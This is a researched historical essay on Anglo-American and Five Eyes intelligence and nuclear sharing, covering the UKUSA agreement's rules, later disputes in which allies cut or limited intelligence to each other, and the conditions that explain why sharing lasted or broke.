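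AUKUS raises a different problem under the same treaty. A country without nuclear weapons may use nuclear material in submarines, but inspectors cannot follow that material as closely as they follow fuel in a power station. Australia will be the first such country to use this exception. The three governments say that the sealed power units will make the fuel hard to divert, and that Australia will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel. These assurances reduce the risk from Australia, but another country might cite the precedent and offer weaker ones.

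Parliament has had less control over the 1958 agreement than Congress has. The British government presented the 2024 amendment to Parliament on 26 July and could bring it into force unless either house passed a resolution against it before 23 October. MPs did not have to vote for it, and they were in recess for much of that time. Congress could also let an agreement through without a vote, but its specialist committee had written the conditions and could question officials in secret about classified details.

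The removal of the expiry date also ended the one regular occasion on which ministers had to bring the agreement back to Parliament. The Ministry of Defence says the government will follow the usual procedure for any future amendment that requires ratification. That gives MPs a chance to object to changes, but no say over whether to continue the agreement as it stands.

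## How does Five Eyes sharing work, and why did it survive 1946?

In early 1943, while the US War Department was refusing to give Britain its atomic results, it was also negotiating with British codebreakers. In May it reached an agreement, which historians usually call BRUSA, with the Government Code and Cypher School, the codebreaking organisation at Bletchley Park that later became GCHQ. An approval sheet from the U.S. War Department (1943) shows that the Secretary of War's office accepted the agreement on 15 June, two months before Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement. The exchange that BRUSA put in writing outlasted the atomic one and grew into the Five Eyes.

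### From BRUSA to UKUSA

BRUSA dealt with intelligence from enemy codes and ciphers. The Americans took main responsibility for Japanese army and air force codes, and the British for German and Italian ones. O'Reilly's *Agreement between the War Department and G.C.&C.S* reproduces the agreement's opening, which calls for the same security methods in both countries "at every level". Neither country could protect its sources alone. If an American commander used a decrypted message carelessly, Germany might change a cipher that the British were reading.

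The US Navy had its own arrangements with the British. The *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security Agency, which now handles American signals intelligence, traces today's partnership to these separate wartime relationships. They also included Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

On 12 September 1945 Truman authorised the Army and Navy to continue working with the British on communications intelligence, and to extend, change or end the collaboration as American interests required. In October Sir Edward Travis, the head of the British codebreakers, came to Washington to propose a permanent arrangement. The minutes of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945), which represented the American codebreakers, record that he wanted a "partnership" in every branch of the work. He argued that the branches were hard to separate, so limiting what was shared in one would weaken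 the others. When General Clayton Bissell, the Army's intelligence chief, asked what might end such an agreement, the two men agreed that it should last only as long as it benefited both sides.

The US Navy wanted to share less. When the negotiators met again on 1 November, Travis said that London had authorised him to arrange complete collaboration, and that exceptions would cause suspicion. Admiral Joseph Redman, chairman of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board, replied that the British could not expect that much, according to the board's minutes (1945). The Navy insisted on a right to withhold methods, and Travis accepted, subject to approval from London.

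Britain and the United States signed the agreement on 5 March 1946. They also called this one BRUSA at first, but by 1956 it had become the UK-US agreement (The National Archives, *Records relating to the development of the 1946 'UKUSA' Agreement*). GCHQ and the NSA released the main papers in 2010. Most date from 1956 or earlier, so outsiders know the early rules much better than the current ones.

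### The rules of exchange

The draft that the negotiators approved on 1 November, printed in the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), has twelve short clauses. It commits the partners to exchange the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications:

- collecting messages
- acquiring documents and equipment, such as codebooks
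- traffic analysis, which means learning from call signs, message headings and patterns of transmission without reading the text
- cryptanalysis, or breaking codes and ciphers
- decrypting and translating messages
- finding out how foreign communications are organised and run.

Partners exchange signals intelligence by default, and one that wants to exclude some of its work needs the other's agreement. One American general suggested that giving notice should be enough, since agreement might not always be possible, but his colleagues kept the stricter rule because it would push the partners to settle their differences. Under the Quebec Agreement, by contrast, the British had to show that disclosing information about large atomic plants would help to finish the bomb.

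Methods are the main exception. Either partner may decide on its own to withhold a method when its "special interests" require it, but it must notify the other and describe the method well enough to convey its importance. Although the withholding partner judges whether the description is good enough, the other at least learns that a method is being withheld and can ask about it.

The agreement also bars either partner from revealing the agreement's existence to a third party, or working with a third party on communications intelligence, without the other's consent. This restriction is broader than the usual third-party rule and closer to the secrecy clause in the Quebec Agreement.

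Another clause bars passing the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other partner consents. Commodore Thomas Inglis, of US naval intelligence, had worried that British officials might let companies see it. Travis reassured him by pointing out that the Americans could end the agreement whenever they liked. Either partner can end it on notice, with no minimum term, so it is formally less secure than the 1958 nuclear agreement.

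Specialists wrote the detailed rules afterwards, in appendices. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British Comint Agreement* compares the 1946 and 1948 versions. Both required common security standards. Only people who had passed special checks and needed the information could see it. Each country told the other which departments received the most sensitive material and roughly how many people were cleared for it. Those people had to stay silent for life, even if someone else published the secret. Under the 1948 rules, anyone who stopped seeing the most sensitive material had to wait a year before taking a job in which a foreign power might question them.

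Each country also posts liaison officers to the other's agencies. These officers normally have free access to the sections that produce the intelligence, except those holding material the partners have agreed not to exchange.

### The path of one message

Suppose that in 1948 a British station intercepts an enciphered radio message from a foreign army. The British send the Americans a copy without waiting for a request, because the rules call for one copy of every item of raw traffic. The copy may go by courier or by radio. The partners planned to reserve at least six channels on transatlantic radio circuits for this work.

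Analysts in both countries can now study the message's call signs and heading without reading its contents, and they can ask any of the partners' agencies directly for bearings on the transmitter. If British codebreakers then decrypt the message, Britain does not automatically send the text to the United States, because neither country could translate everything it decrypted, and sending it all would have swamped the other. But the Americans can ask for any decrypt, and their liaison officers in Britain can search the untranslated material for anything of interest to Washington.

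Once the British translate the message, even in part, they routinely send the translation to the Americans, who can ask for it by radio if they need it urgently. Officials in Washington mark it top secret, give it a codeword, and show it only to cleared readers who need it.

An American commander may still be unable to act freely on the intelligence. In wartime, the 1948 rules require a cover story wherever possible, such as a reconnaissance flight that the enemy will blame for the discovery. The commander must also weigh the military gain against the damage to other operations if the enemy realises its messages are being read and changes its ciphers. In peacetime, protecting the source comes first.

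### What the partners keep back

Travis offered to share the messages themselves but not every British assessment of them, because ministries in London wrote their own and he had no authority to promise those. Washington could therefore read a foreign ambassador's cable home without learning what the Foreign Office concluded from it. The partners would share supporting information from other sources only if it applied to the technical work and did not harm national interests.

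Travis also expected that each country might have a few "domestic" problems to keep to itself. Censors have removed his examples from the minutes and blacked out an entire appendix that the partners added in 1948. Other appendices refer to that appendix as an exception to the routine exchange of raw messages and translations. The exception may be important, but outsiders cannot tell what it covers.

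The exchange doesn't cover the partners' own communications, because the 1945 draft defines foreign countries to exclude the United States, the British Empire and the Commonwealth. But the draft contains no promise by the partners not to spy on each other.

### Dividing the work and adding partners

In 1946 Britain and the United States intended to integrate their intelligence work gradually. By 1948 they had decided that neither could accept fixed commitments, because each had to meet its own government's needs. They would instead divide tasks informally, and either could change the arrangement, sometimes without warning. A partner that gave up a task would try to keep intercepting any messages that only its stations could hear. These rules were looser than the division by region that published accounts of the Five Eyes often describe, in which Australia, for example, covers South-East Asia.

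Geography largely determined who covered what anyway, since a radio station can intercept only the signals that reach it. Britain had far less money than the United States, but its territories around the world were one of its great advantages. The British station in Hong Kong was reportedly useful to the NSA during the Vietnam War.

The Dominions, the self-governing members of the Commonwealth, offered more locations. The 1945 draft treated them as neither parties nor third parties. Americans could deal with most of them only through Britain or with its approval. For Canada, they only had to hear British views first. Travis said it would be embarrassing to leave Canada out. General Preston Corderman, who ran the US Army's codebreaking, feared that Canada might play the two larger countries off against each other if both could approve what it received. Any Dominion that joined the work would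 have to follow the main rules on security and third parties, even though it had not signed the agreement.

Hosting a station did not guarantee access to the results. Travis told the Americans that some places, whose names censors have removed, would not receive decrypted intelligence in return. Local commanders there would get only what they needed for immediate military purposes.

Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). A 1953–56 file at The National Archives includes an appendix on collaboration with Commonwealth countries and an annex on Australia and New Zealand. The NSA calls all three countries "second parties" to distinguish them from outsiders. The name "Five Eyes" comes from a marking on documents that only the five countries' eyes may see.

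### Why one exchange survived and the other did not

The atomic talks deadlocked about six weeks after Britain and the United States signed the signals intelligence agreement. The McMahon Act followed that summer. The same president was in office throughout, and Britain asked for close cooperation in both fields.

One reason intelligence sharing with Britain survived is that no statute restricted it as the McMahon Act restricted sharing atomic information, so Truman could let it continue on his own authority. But American officials had stopped most atomic sharing before the Act existed, so the absence of a law cannot explain why they wanted to keep cooperating on codebreaking. When Congress did legislate in 1950, it made leaking communications intelligence a crime but let the president decide who was authorised to receive it. This allowed sharing with allies, which the McMahon Act had largely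 prevented for atomic information.

Secrecy from legislators is a weaker explanation, because the Quebec Agreement was also kept secret, which hurt it. Unlike Roosevelt's atomic promises, the signals intelligence agreement was written by the people who would use it. They argued over single words, replacing "necessary" with "applicable" in one clause because they expected technicians to disagree about what was necessary. The atomic memorandum that Truman and Attlee signed two weeks later left its main promise undefined.

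Secrecy probably did help by keeping codebreaking out of public debate. After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy, but few people outside government were asking who controlled codebreaking. Legislators knew something about it. During their investigation of the Pearl Harbor attack in autumn 1945, the US Navy gave the inquiry's lawyer the intercepted messages he needed, after explaining why he should protect the source. But they do not seem to have learned of the new agreement with Britain, which General Hoyt Vandenberg signed for the United States. The year after he signed it, his uncle, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, was one of the legislators who objected when they learned about Britain's atomic veto.

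The two governments could also keep an agreement secret when they wanted to. They did not publish this one, even though it was signed under the same UN Charter that the Americans cited a few weeks later against a secret atomic agreement.

Mutual need better explains why intelligence sharing survived 1946. The Americans no longer needed British scientists for atomic energy, but in signals intelligence each country kept supplying new messages and translations that the other would have struggled to obtain alone. This explanation is more convincing because it also fits atomic energy, where cooperation continued on uranium ore, which the Americans still needed.

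Signals intelligence also loses value quickly, because foreign governments change their ciphers and last month's translations are little help in reading next month's messages. A partner that left the exchange would soon feel the loss. But codebreaking methods, like the designs of atomic plants, can stay useful for years after an exchange ends, which may be why the US Navy insisted on being able to withhold them.

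Yet the partners agreed to share methods in most cases, so the lasting value of a secret was not enough by itself to make the Americans refuse. Britain was already one of the world's leading codebreaking powers and had been reading German ciphers before the United States entered the war. American help with codebreaking therefore did not give Britain a capability that Washington would have preferred it to lack, whereas help with a plutonium plant would have.

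The Soviet threat gave Britain and the United States a reason to keep working together, as Ed Hampshire, a specialist at Britain's National Archives, notes in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. But the same threat existed in atomic affairs, so it cannot explain why intelligence sharing survived 1946 and atomic sharing did not.

### The price of secrecy

Neither Congress nor Parliament voted on the agreement, and GCHQ did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, as Newsday reports. Voters could not read its terms until 2010. Australia joined in 1956, but its prime minister reportedly did not learn of the agreement until 1973.

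This secrecy may have protected the exchange from the kind of anger the Quebec Agreement provoked in 1947. It also made it hard for legislators, and even harder for ordinary citizens, to get answers to basic questions, such as whether the benefits were fair or whether an agency could obtain from a partner what its own law would not let it collect.

The second question reached a British court after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013. Campaigners complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against the intelligence services. In February 2015 it ruled that, until the previous December, the rules under which GCHQ received the communications of people in Britain from two NSA programmes had broken human rights law, because the government had kept its safeguards secret. The government disclosed some of them during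 the case, and the tribunal found that this made the arrangement lawful, so GCHQ could go on receiving the material.

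## When have allies cut off or limited intelligence to each other?

Intelligence sharing survived 1946, but governments have since interrupted it, or threatened to, in quarrels that mostly had little to do with intelligence.

| Dispute | What stopped | Why | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US against Britain, 1973 | CIA and other agencies' cooperation, at least on paper | Britain put consulting Europe first | Unclear, probably brief | Much of the routine work |
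| US against New Zealand, 1985 | Much American intelligence, and joint exercises | New Zealand refused a warship that might carry nuclear weapons | About 24 years until full sharing | Five Eyes membership |
| Germany against US, 2015 | Internet data from one German station | The NSA would not justify its search terms | About eight months | Phone and fax interception |
| US against Britain and Germany, 2019–20 | Nothing, as far as outsiders can tell | Huawei equipment in mobile networks | Threat only | Normal sharing |
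| US against Ukraine, March 2025 | Much battlefield intelligence | Pressure to negotiate with Russia | About a week | Reportedly, some defensive information |
| Britain against US, 2025 | Intelligence on suspected drug boats | Fear of complicity in illegal strikes | No public end date | Other sharing |
| Israel against Britain, 2026 | An unspecified part, according to an Israeli official | British sanctions over settlements | Unclear | Unclear |
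| US against Ukraine, October 2026 | Missile warnings, according to Ukraine | Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries | Three days to a week; Washington denies any pause | Other intelligence |

Ukraine has no defence treaty with the United States, and Israel has none with Britain, so they are allies only in a loose sense.

### Kissinger's order of 1973

In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, was promoting a "Year of Europe" to renew America's ties with its European allies. Edward Heath, who had just taken Britain into the European Economic Community, insisted on consulting the other members about it. That August Kissinger ordered the CIA and other agencies to stop cooperating with the British, according to Air Mail's review of Michael Smith's book *The Real Special Relationship*. The University of Warwick quotes a transcript in which he told Nixon "we should show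 our teeth".

The order seems to have had less effect than its wording suggests. An article on the website E-International Relations says only that the flow of information from the NSA and CIA "temporarily slowed down". *A Most Divisive Year*, a thesis based on archives in both countries, concludes that relations between the leaders suffered while cooperation between their bureaucracies "continued unabated". Both could be right, since a slowdown of a few days or weeks might make little difference to cooperation over a whole year. Nuclear talks also continued during the quarrel. According to a note in the US State Department's *United Kingdom, 1973–1976*, Kissinger discussed a multiple-warhead version of the Poseidon missile with Britain's Cabinet Secretary, Sir Burke Trend, on 30 July.

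Heath soon had a chance to retaliate. When the Yom Kippur War broke out in October, the Americans wanted to fly spy planes over the Middle East from bases in Britain and Cyprus, and Heath imposed heavy restrictions. The Americans still flew the missions, using SR-71 aircraft from the eastern United States, but the flights were very long and required repeated refuelling in the air. According to Warwick's account, the ill feeling over these flights lasted until summer 1974, some months after Heath had left office.

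### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984 under David Lange, had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. In early 1985 it refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship was nuclear-capable. Within days the United States cut "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*.

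Accounts differ on how much intelligence the United States stopped sharing with New Zealand. A December 1985 newspaper report in Papers Past says that Washington halted intelligence sharing, while EBSCO says that it greatly reduced defence and intelligence cooperation. A reduction is more likely, because New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes and opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989.

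The United States lost little by punishing New Zealand. A Defense Department official said in the same newspaper report that Washington did not need New Zealand's four frigates or its ports, but wanted "to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty", so the punishment was evidently aimed at other allies too. In August 1986 the United States went further and suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, "pending adequate corrective measures", according to *U.S. suspends treaty tie* on Papers Past.

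The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* argued that New Zealand's forces had weakened because they could not replace the lost intelligence and training. Heritage, a conservative American think tank, was hostile to Lange's policy, but a small military probably did suffer when it could no longer hold exercises with a much larger one. The pressure didn't change the policy, and New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987. It is still in force.

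Relations recovered slowly. A 2005 report carried by DefenceTalk said that no American warship had visited New Zealand since the refusal twenty years earlier. An American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010 said that intelligence ties had been fully restored in August 2009 and that officials should not acknowledge this publicly. A US warship visited in 2016.

### After Snowden

Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed the public much of what the Five Eyes collected, but there is no public sign that any member stopped sharing in protest. Canada's signals intelligence agency did stop giving its partners some metadata (records of who contacted whom) around that time, but it did so because it had found that it was failing to hide identifying details about Canadians. The government did not tell the public until January 2016.

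The leaks did more damage to American relations with Germany, which is outside the Five Eyes. In October 2013 Chancellor Angela Merkel complained to President Obama about reports that the NSA had monitored her phone. The White House replied that the United States "is not monitoring and will not monitor" her communications, a statement that did not deny past monitoring. Germany sought a mutual promise not to spy but did not get one. In July 2014 it told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave the country.

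German agencies kept working with the Americans through all this. The one reported cut came in May 2015, after it emerged that the NSA had asked Germany's foreign intelligence service to search for European targets. According to German press reports, the service stopped passing on internet data from its station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria because the NSA would not give a reason for each search term. It kept sharing intercepted calls and faxes, and had reportedly resumed sharing the internet data by January 2016.

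### The threat over Huawei

In 2019 the first Trump administration pressed allies to keep Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that China could use the company's equipment to spy. In March the American ambassador in Berlin warned the German government by letter that the United States might have to scale back intelligence sharing. American officials gave Britain similar warnings.

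Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei play a limited role anyway. Earlier that month, Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, had said he had "no reason to think" this would harm intelligence ties with the Americans. He seems to have been right. Two days after the decision, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said in London that the Five Eyes relationship would remain. A Republican senator introduced a bill to ban intelligence sharing with countries that used Huawei's 5G equipment, but it did not pass.

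In July 2020 Britain reversed its January decision and ordered mobile companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027, as Washington had wanted. The American threat to limit intelligence sharing was probably not the main reason. British ministers pointed to new American sanctions that cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, which meant British experts could no longer be confident about the security of its future equipment. Many Conservative MPs had also opposed the January decision.

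### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

The United States used intelligence more openly as leverage against Ukraine. On 28 February 2025 Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in front of television cameras at the White House. Within days the United States paused military aid and then intelligence sharing. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the intelligence pause on 5 March. Press reports disagreed about its extent, and some said Washington still supplied information for defence. Ukraine also lost access to commercial satellite images it had received through a US government programme.

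Sharing resumed on 11 March, the day Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. This is the clearest example of an intelligence cut followed by a concession, although the halt in arms deliveries was also putting pressure on Kyiv.

In November 2025 the administration threatened to suspend aid again unless Ukraine accepted a peace framework by Thanksgiving. Bloomberg Government's *Cutoff of US Intelligence Could Harm Ukraine More Than Arms Halt* (2025) argued that losing intelligence might be worse than losing weapons, because Europe had already replaced some of the American arms.

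The next dispute came in October 2026, when American officials told Ukrainian commanders that Washington would hold Kyiv responsible for any strikes on Russian energy sites during a newly announced ceasefire (Rushton, *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). The threat to cut intelligence sharing also covered the scheme through which European countries buy American weapons for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's reporting. On 13 October Zelensky confirmed the threat but said the United States had not acted on it (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing*, 2026). The next day Ukrainian officials said some forms of intelligence appeared to have stopped (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026).

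The missing intelligence included warnings of Russian ballistic missiles, which arrive so fast that civilians have little chance to take shelter without an early alert. Zelensky told NBC that sharing had been interrupted and then "de-blocked", according to Reuters' *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says* (2026). Trump had said that week that sharing was continuing. On 19 October Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters, "There has been no pause," according to AFP's *Rubio says no pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026).

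Even the Ukrainian accounts differ on how long the interruption lasted. Zelensky spoke of a three-day suspension, but Murdoch (2026), in *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*, described a week of attacks on Kyiv without advance alerts. Perhaps different kinds of intelligence came back on different days. The warnings could have stopped because of a technical fault rather than an order from Washington, but Shulha of Radio Svoboda reported that Zelensky did not believe this. The timing supports him, since the warnings stopped within days of the threat, but nobody has published an order to stop them.

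If the cut was deliberate, it's not clear that it worked. On 18 October, the day Zelensky's interview appeared, Trump was still complaining that Ukraine was targeting Russian refineries.

### When smaller partners hold back

Allies have also withheld intelligence from the United States. In autumn 2025 the American military was attacking boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reports that Britain, which had long helped to identify such vessels, stopped because it considered the attacks illegal and did not want to be complicit. Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* notes that the prime minister's office did not deny the report. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it false and said that nothing had impeded American operations.

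Other countries also set limits. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said publicly that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans. In a letter to the US director of national intelligence, the Democratic congressmen Himes and Castro (2025) quote one of the Dutch heads as saying, "Sometimes we don't share things anymore." The Dutch limits went beyond one disputed operation and also covered intelligence on Russia.

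Britain's decision probably did Washington little harm. According to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*, American officials said they had other sources and that losing the British information would not seriously weaken their operations. Colombia could have done more harm. The same article cites a congressman's figure that Colombia supplied about 85 per cent of the actionable intelligence used by the American task force in the region from January 2024 to June 2025. President Gustavo Petro ordered his security forces to suspend intelligence sharing, but Colombian ministers softened the order within days.

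In September 2026, after Britain imposed sanctions over Israeli settlements in the West Bank, the head of Israel's public diplomacy directorate said that Israel would reduce intelligence cooperation with Britain (Israel National News, *National Public Diplomacy Director*, 2026). The British foreign secretary was confident that sharing would continue (Harding, *UK confident Israel intelligence sharing to continue despite 'damaging' sanctions backlash*, 2026). Israel has not said publicly what it held back, if anything. The following month, Rogan predicted in *Election over, Israel-UK intelligence cooperation will thrive again* (2026) that cooperation would recover now that Israel had held its election.

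### Partial cuts and patchy evidence

None of these disputes is known to have ended all intelligence sharing between two countries. Governments usually stopped sharing one kind of information, or stopped sharing for one purpose, and continued to share the rest. Specialists often kept working together while their leaders quarrelled, most clearly in 1973 and in Germany after Snowden. As in 1946, each side needed what the other produced.

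Ukraine had less protection of this kind. It gives the United States useful information about Russian weapons and tactics, but the United States can manage without that help for a week, while Ukraine cannot replace American missile warnings. New Zealand was in a similar position in 1985, but it was not at war and could wait. That may be why it kept its policy for decades, while Ukraine made a concession within days in March 2025.

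The public evidence is biased because it mostly covers cuts that someone wanted to reveal. A government that loses intelligence may keep quiet to avoid looking weak, and one that withholds it may not want to admit to using it as a weapon. For example, the main evidence that Washington briefly cut off Britain in late 1994, during a disagreement over the war in Bosnia, is a BBC journalist's assertion, which E-International Relations repeats. An ally may also not know that it is losing intelligence. Ukraine noticed in 2026 because missiles landed without warning, but an ally that stops receiving some diplomatic intercepts might assume there was nothing to report.

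Cutting off intelligence can also do harm that appears only later. Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026) reports that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has been looking for new partners to make Britain less dependent on American data. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a wider trend towards autonomy among American allies. Building satellites and interception stations takes years, so these countries will remain dependent for some time. But if they succeed, the United States will have less leverage over them, and perhaps less access to what they collect.

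## Which conditions best explain why sharing lasted or broke?

Seven conditions might explain why some sharing between allies lasted and some did not: binding law, an informed legislature, an ally with something to give, mutual dependence, a common enemy, staff who work alongside each other, and good security. The table applies them to six cases, and some of its entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Legal form | What the legislature knew | Ally's own contribution | Mutual dependence | Shared threat | Embedded staff | Security breaches |
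|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1943–46 (ended) | Secret executive agreement | Almost nothing until 1947 | Early research, a few dozen scientists | Weak once the bomb worked, except for ore | Germany and Japan, until 1945 | British scientists in American laboratories | Nunn May exposed in 1946, Fuchs not yet |
| Modus vivendi, 1948–50 (stalled) | Committee minutes | Leading members of Congress knew | Uranium ore | Strong but lopsided | Soviet Union | Few, mostly visits | Fuchs, 1950 |
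| Mutual Defense Agreement, since 1958 (lasted) | Agreement under a statute | Congress wrote the conditions | Working bombs and laboratories | Two-way, but Britain needs it more | Soviet Union, later Russia | Joint working groups | None known to have stopped it |
| UKUSA, since 1946 (lasted) | Secret agreement that either side can end | Apparently nothing at first | Codebreakers, stations worldwide | Strong both ways | Soviet Union, later others | Liaison officers | Maclean, Philby, Snowden |
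| New Zealand after 1985 (reduced) | Defence treaty suspended, agency ties kept | The quarrel was public, the ties mostly secret | Interception in the Pacific | Slight for the US, heavy for New Zealand | Soviet Union, but far away | Liaison officers stayed | None behind the cut |
| France, from 1959 (little, then secret help) | Public agreements, secret understandings | The 1961 agreement was public, the 1970s help secret | Own bombs from 1960 | Slight | Soviet Union | Meetings of experts | American doubts about French security |

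### Law and secrecy

UKUSA is the strongest counterexample to the idea that firm law makes sharing last. Either partner may leave on notice, yet it is twelve years older than the nuclear agreement and has never lapsed. The signals intelligence exchange with New Zealand also continued, in reduced form, after the United States suspended its treaty promise to defend the country in 1986. Battersby and Ball (2023), in *The Phantom Eye*, describe the Five Eyes as an arrangement between agencies, not an alliance between nations. On their account, it exists to share information and does not require governments to agree on policy, so it can survive their disagreements.

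Laws have stopped sharing more reliably than they have produced it. The McMahon Act kept most weapon designs from Britain for twelve years, but loosening it in 1951 changed little. *Stalking Horses*, a history of Britain's civil nuclear programme, quotes Roger Makins, then a senior Foreign Office official, as observing at the time that earlier experience showed how American lawyers could "completely frustrate the purpose of an agreement". But a president who wants to share can get around even a ban, as Nixon did with his "negative guidance" to France.

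UKUSA is also evidence against the idea that keeping legislators informed is essential. Secrecy badly hurt the Quebec Agreement but seems not to have harmed UKUSA, probably because UKUSA needed no new law and gave Britain no veto over an American weapon. Informing Congress did not guarantee success either. Leading members knew about the modus vivendi, but Britain still got little information from it.

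### Enemies and spies

A shared enemy did not preserve nuclear sharing between 1946 and 1950, even as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The end of the Cold War also counts against this explanation, because both the nuclear and the intelligence exchange outlived the enemy they had been aimed at. According to NSA's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations*, an in-house history, the partners had trouble identifying targets after 1991 but the arrangements remained solid. The agency is not a neutral judge of how solid they were, but the exchange did continue.

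Spy scandals disrupted some kinds of sharing but not others. The Fuchs case froze the talks on a joint bomb programme. But intelligence ties with Britain survived the defection of Donald Maclean and the exposure of Kim Philby, who had spied for Moscow while serving as British intelligence's link with the CIA in Washington. Even the exchange of intelligence about Soviet atomic weapons seems to have survived the Fuchs case largely unharmed.

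Spies can disrupt intelligence sharing, as they did when Australia lost its share for years. In March 1948 the head of MI5 flew to Australia to tell the prime minister, Ben Chifley, about a spy ring run from the Soviet embassy in Canberra. His details were vague, and the authorities could arrest nobody. *Venona in Australia and its Long-term Ramifications* (2000) reports that the Pentagon then banned all information from going to Australia, and that Chifley's government set up a new security service, which failed to satisfy the Americans. According to the NSA history, the board in charge of American signals intelligence stopped sharing with Australia until 1952.

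Washington cut off Australia but not Britain, perhaps because it had little to lose from the ban and a great deal to lose from a break with Britain. Australia had run down its military codebreaking units after the war, and their work with the American forces had already stopped. Another possible reason is that Fuchs was in prison and Maclean had fled, while the spies in Australia were still at large when the ban began. One comparison isn't enough to tell which reason mattered, and Washington may also have welcomed an excuse to withhold technical secrets it did not want to share.

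### Leaders and colleagues

Some historians put more weight on individual leaders. Paul, in *Nuclear Rivals*, sees a definite change in atomic relations in 1945, when Truman succeeded Roosevelt and Attlee replaced Churchill. Baylis and Eames (2023), in *Sharing Nuclear Secrets*, offer a theory of the Anglo-American relationship centered on trust and ambiguity. The publisher's summary says the relationship has "waxed and waned" with the preferences of presidents and prime ministers.

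The problem with this explanation is that the atomic exchange had already broken down once under Roosevelt and Churchill, and UKUSA dates from the time of Truman and Attlee. Suez is an even closer comparison because the same quarrel between the same leaders affected two kinds of cooperation differently. In autumn 1956 it halted negotiations on basing American missiles in Britain, but signals intelligence liaison "continued unabated", according to the NSA history. One difference is that the missile talks were about a future arrangement, whereas the codebreakers were already exchanging intelligence and both countries would have felt the loss at once. Similarly, Fuchs did most damage to a programme that did not yet exist.

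Staff who work together can protect an exchange, but the Quebec case shows that they can do little once a statute restricts it. British scientists had held senior posts at Los Alamos. Lee notes that some were still there when the McMahon Act passed, and they lost access to reports they had read without restriction.

New Zealand's codebreakers had more effective support within the American government. After New Zealand refused the American warship in 1985, powerful people in Washington wanted to end intelligence ties completely. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) reports that Lincoln Faurer, the NSA's director, argued against this. Its evidence comes from the first head of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, who had spent years building the relationship and would naturally be grateful to anyone who defended it. The United States still significantly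 cut what it shared with New Zealand.

But an internal report from the New Zealand agency, quoted in Schneier's *New Zealand Espionage History*, supports the view that the cut was partial. In 1985–86 the agency used raw NSA intercepts for 171 reports on the Pacific islands and international organisations there, and raw material from the NSA and GCHQ for another 238 on Japanese diplomatic cables. New Zealand was also giving something back, as its station at Tangimoana intercepted 165,174 messages that year from targets that included French, Soviet and Vietnamese communications.

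### What each side needed

Mutual dependence explains why sharing lasted or broke better than the other conditions do in the comparison that controls for the most factors. In 1945–46, the same American government refused to give Britain designs for atomic plants but kept cooperating on uranium ore and codebreaking, where it still needed British help.

The modus vivendi is the hardest case for this view. Britain had plenty of ore and the Americans were short of it, yet Britain did badly out of the bargain. *Stalking Horses* distinguishes a country's "sensitivity", which depends on how easily it can replace what a partner withholds, from interdependence, which depends on whether it can retaliate. Britain became more exposed on uranium in return for information that the Americans could ration, and it could not easily retaliate because it needed American aid. Lord Cherwell, back in government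 as Churchill's adviser, later protested that Britain had delayed its own programme and abandoned a reactor with its foundations already laid, all for a "meagre result". He added that the joint ore-buying agency still worked for American benefit.

Being needed helps an ally only while it can credibly threaten to withhold its contribution, and only if that contribution is still current. Britain's nuclear research led the world in 1941, but by 1946 the Americans had absorbed it, and Attlee could only appeal to their sense of fairness.

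France is the strongest counterexample to the idea that an ally's own strength earns it a share. It had tested a bomb by 1960 and was building missiles, yet three American presidents refused to help. In December 1970 the National Security Council's *NSSM 100* (1970) was still weighing French requests for help with ballistic missiles against a policy that restricted such help. American technicians who later discussed weapons safety with the French were impressed to find French practice on a par with their own, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The main obstacle had been American distrust of de Gaulle, not a lack of French competence.

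### Britain's bomb or the Soviet threat?

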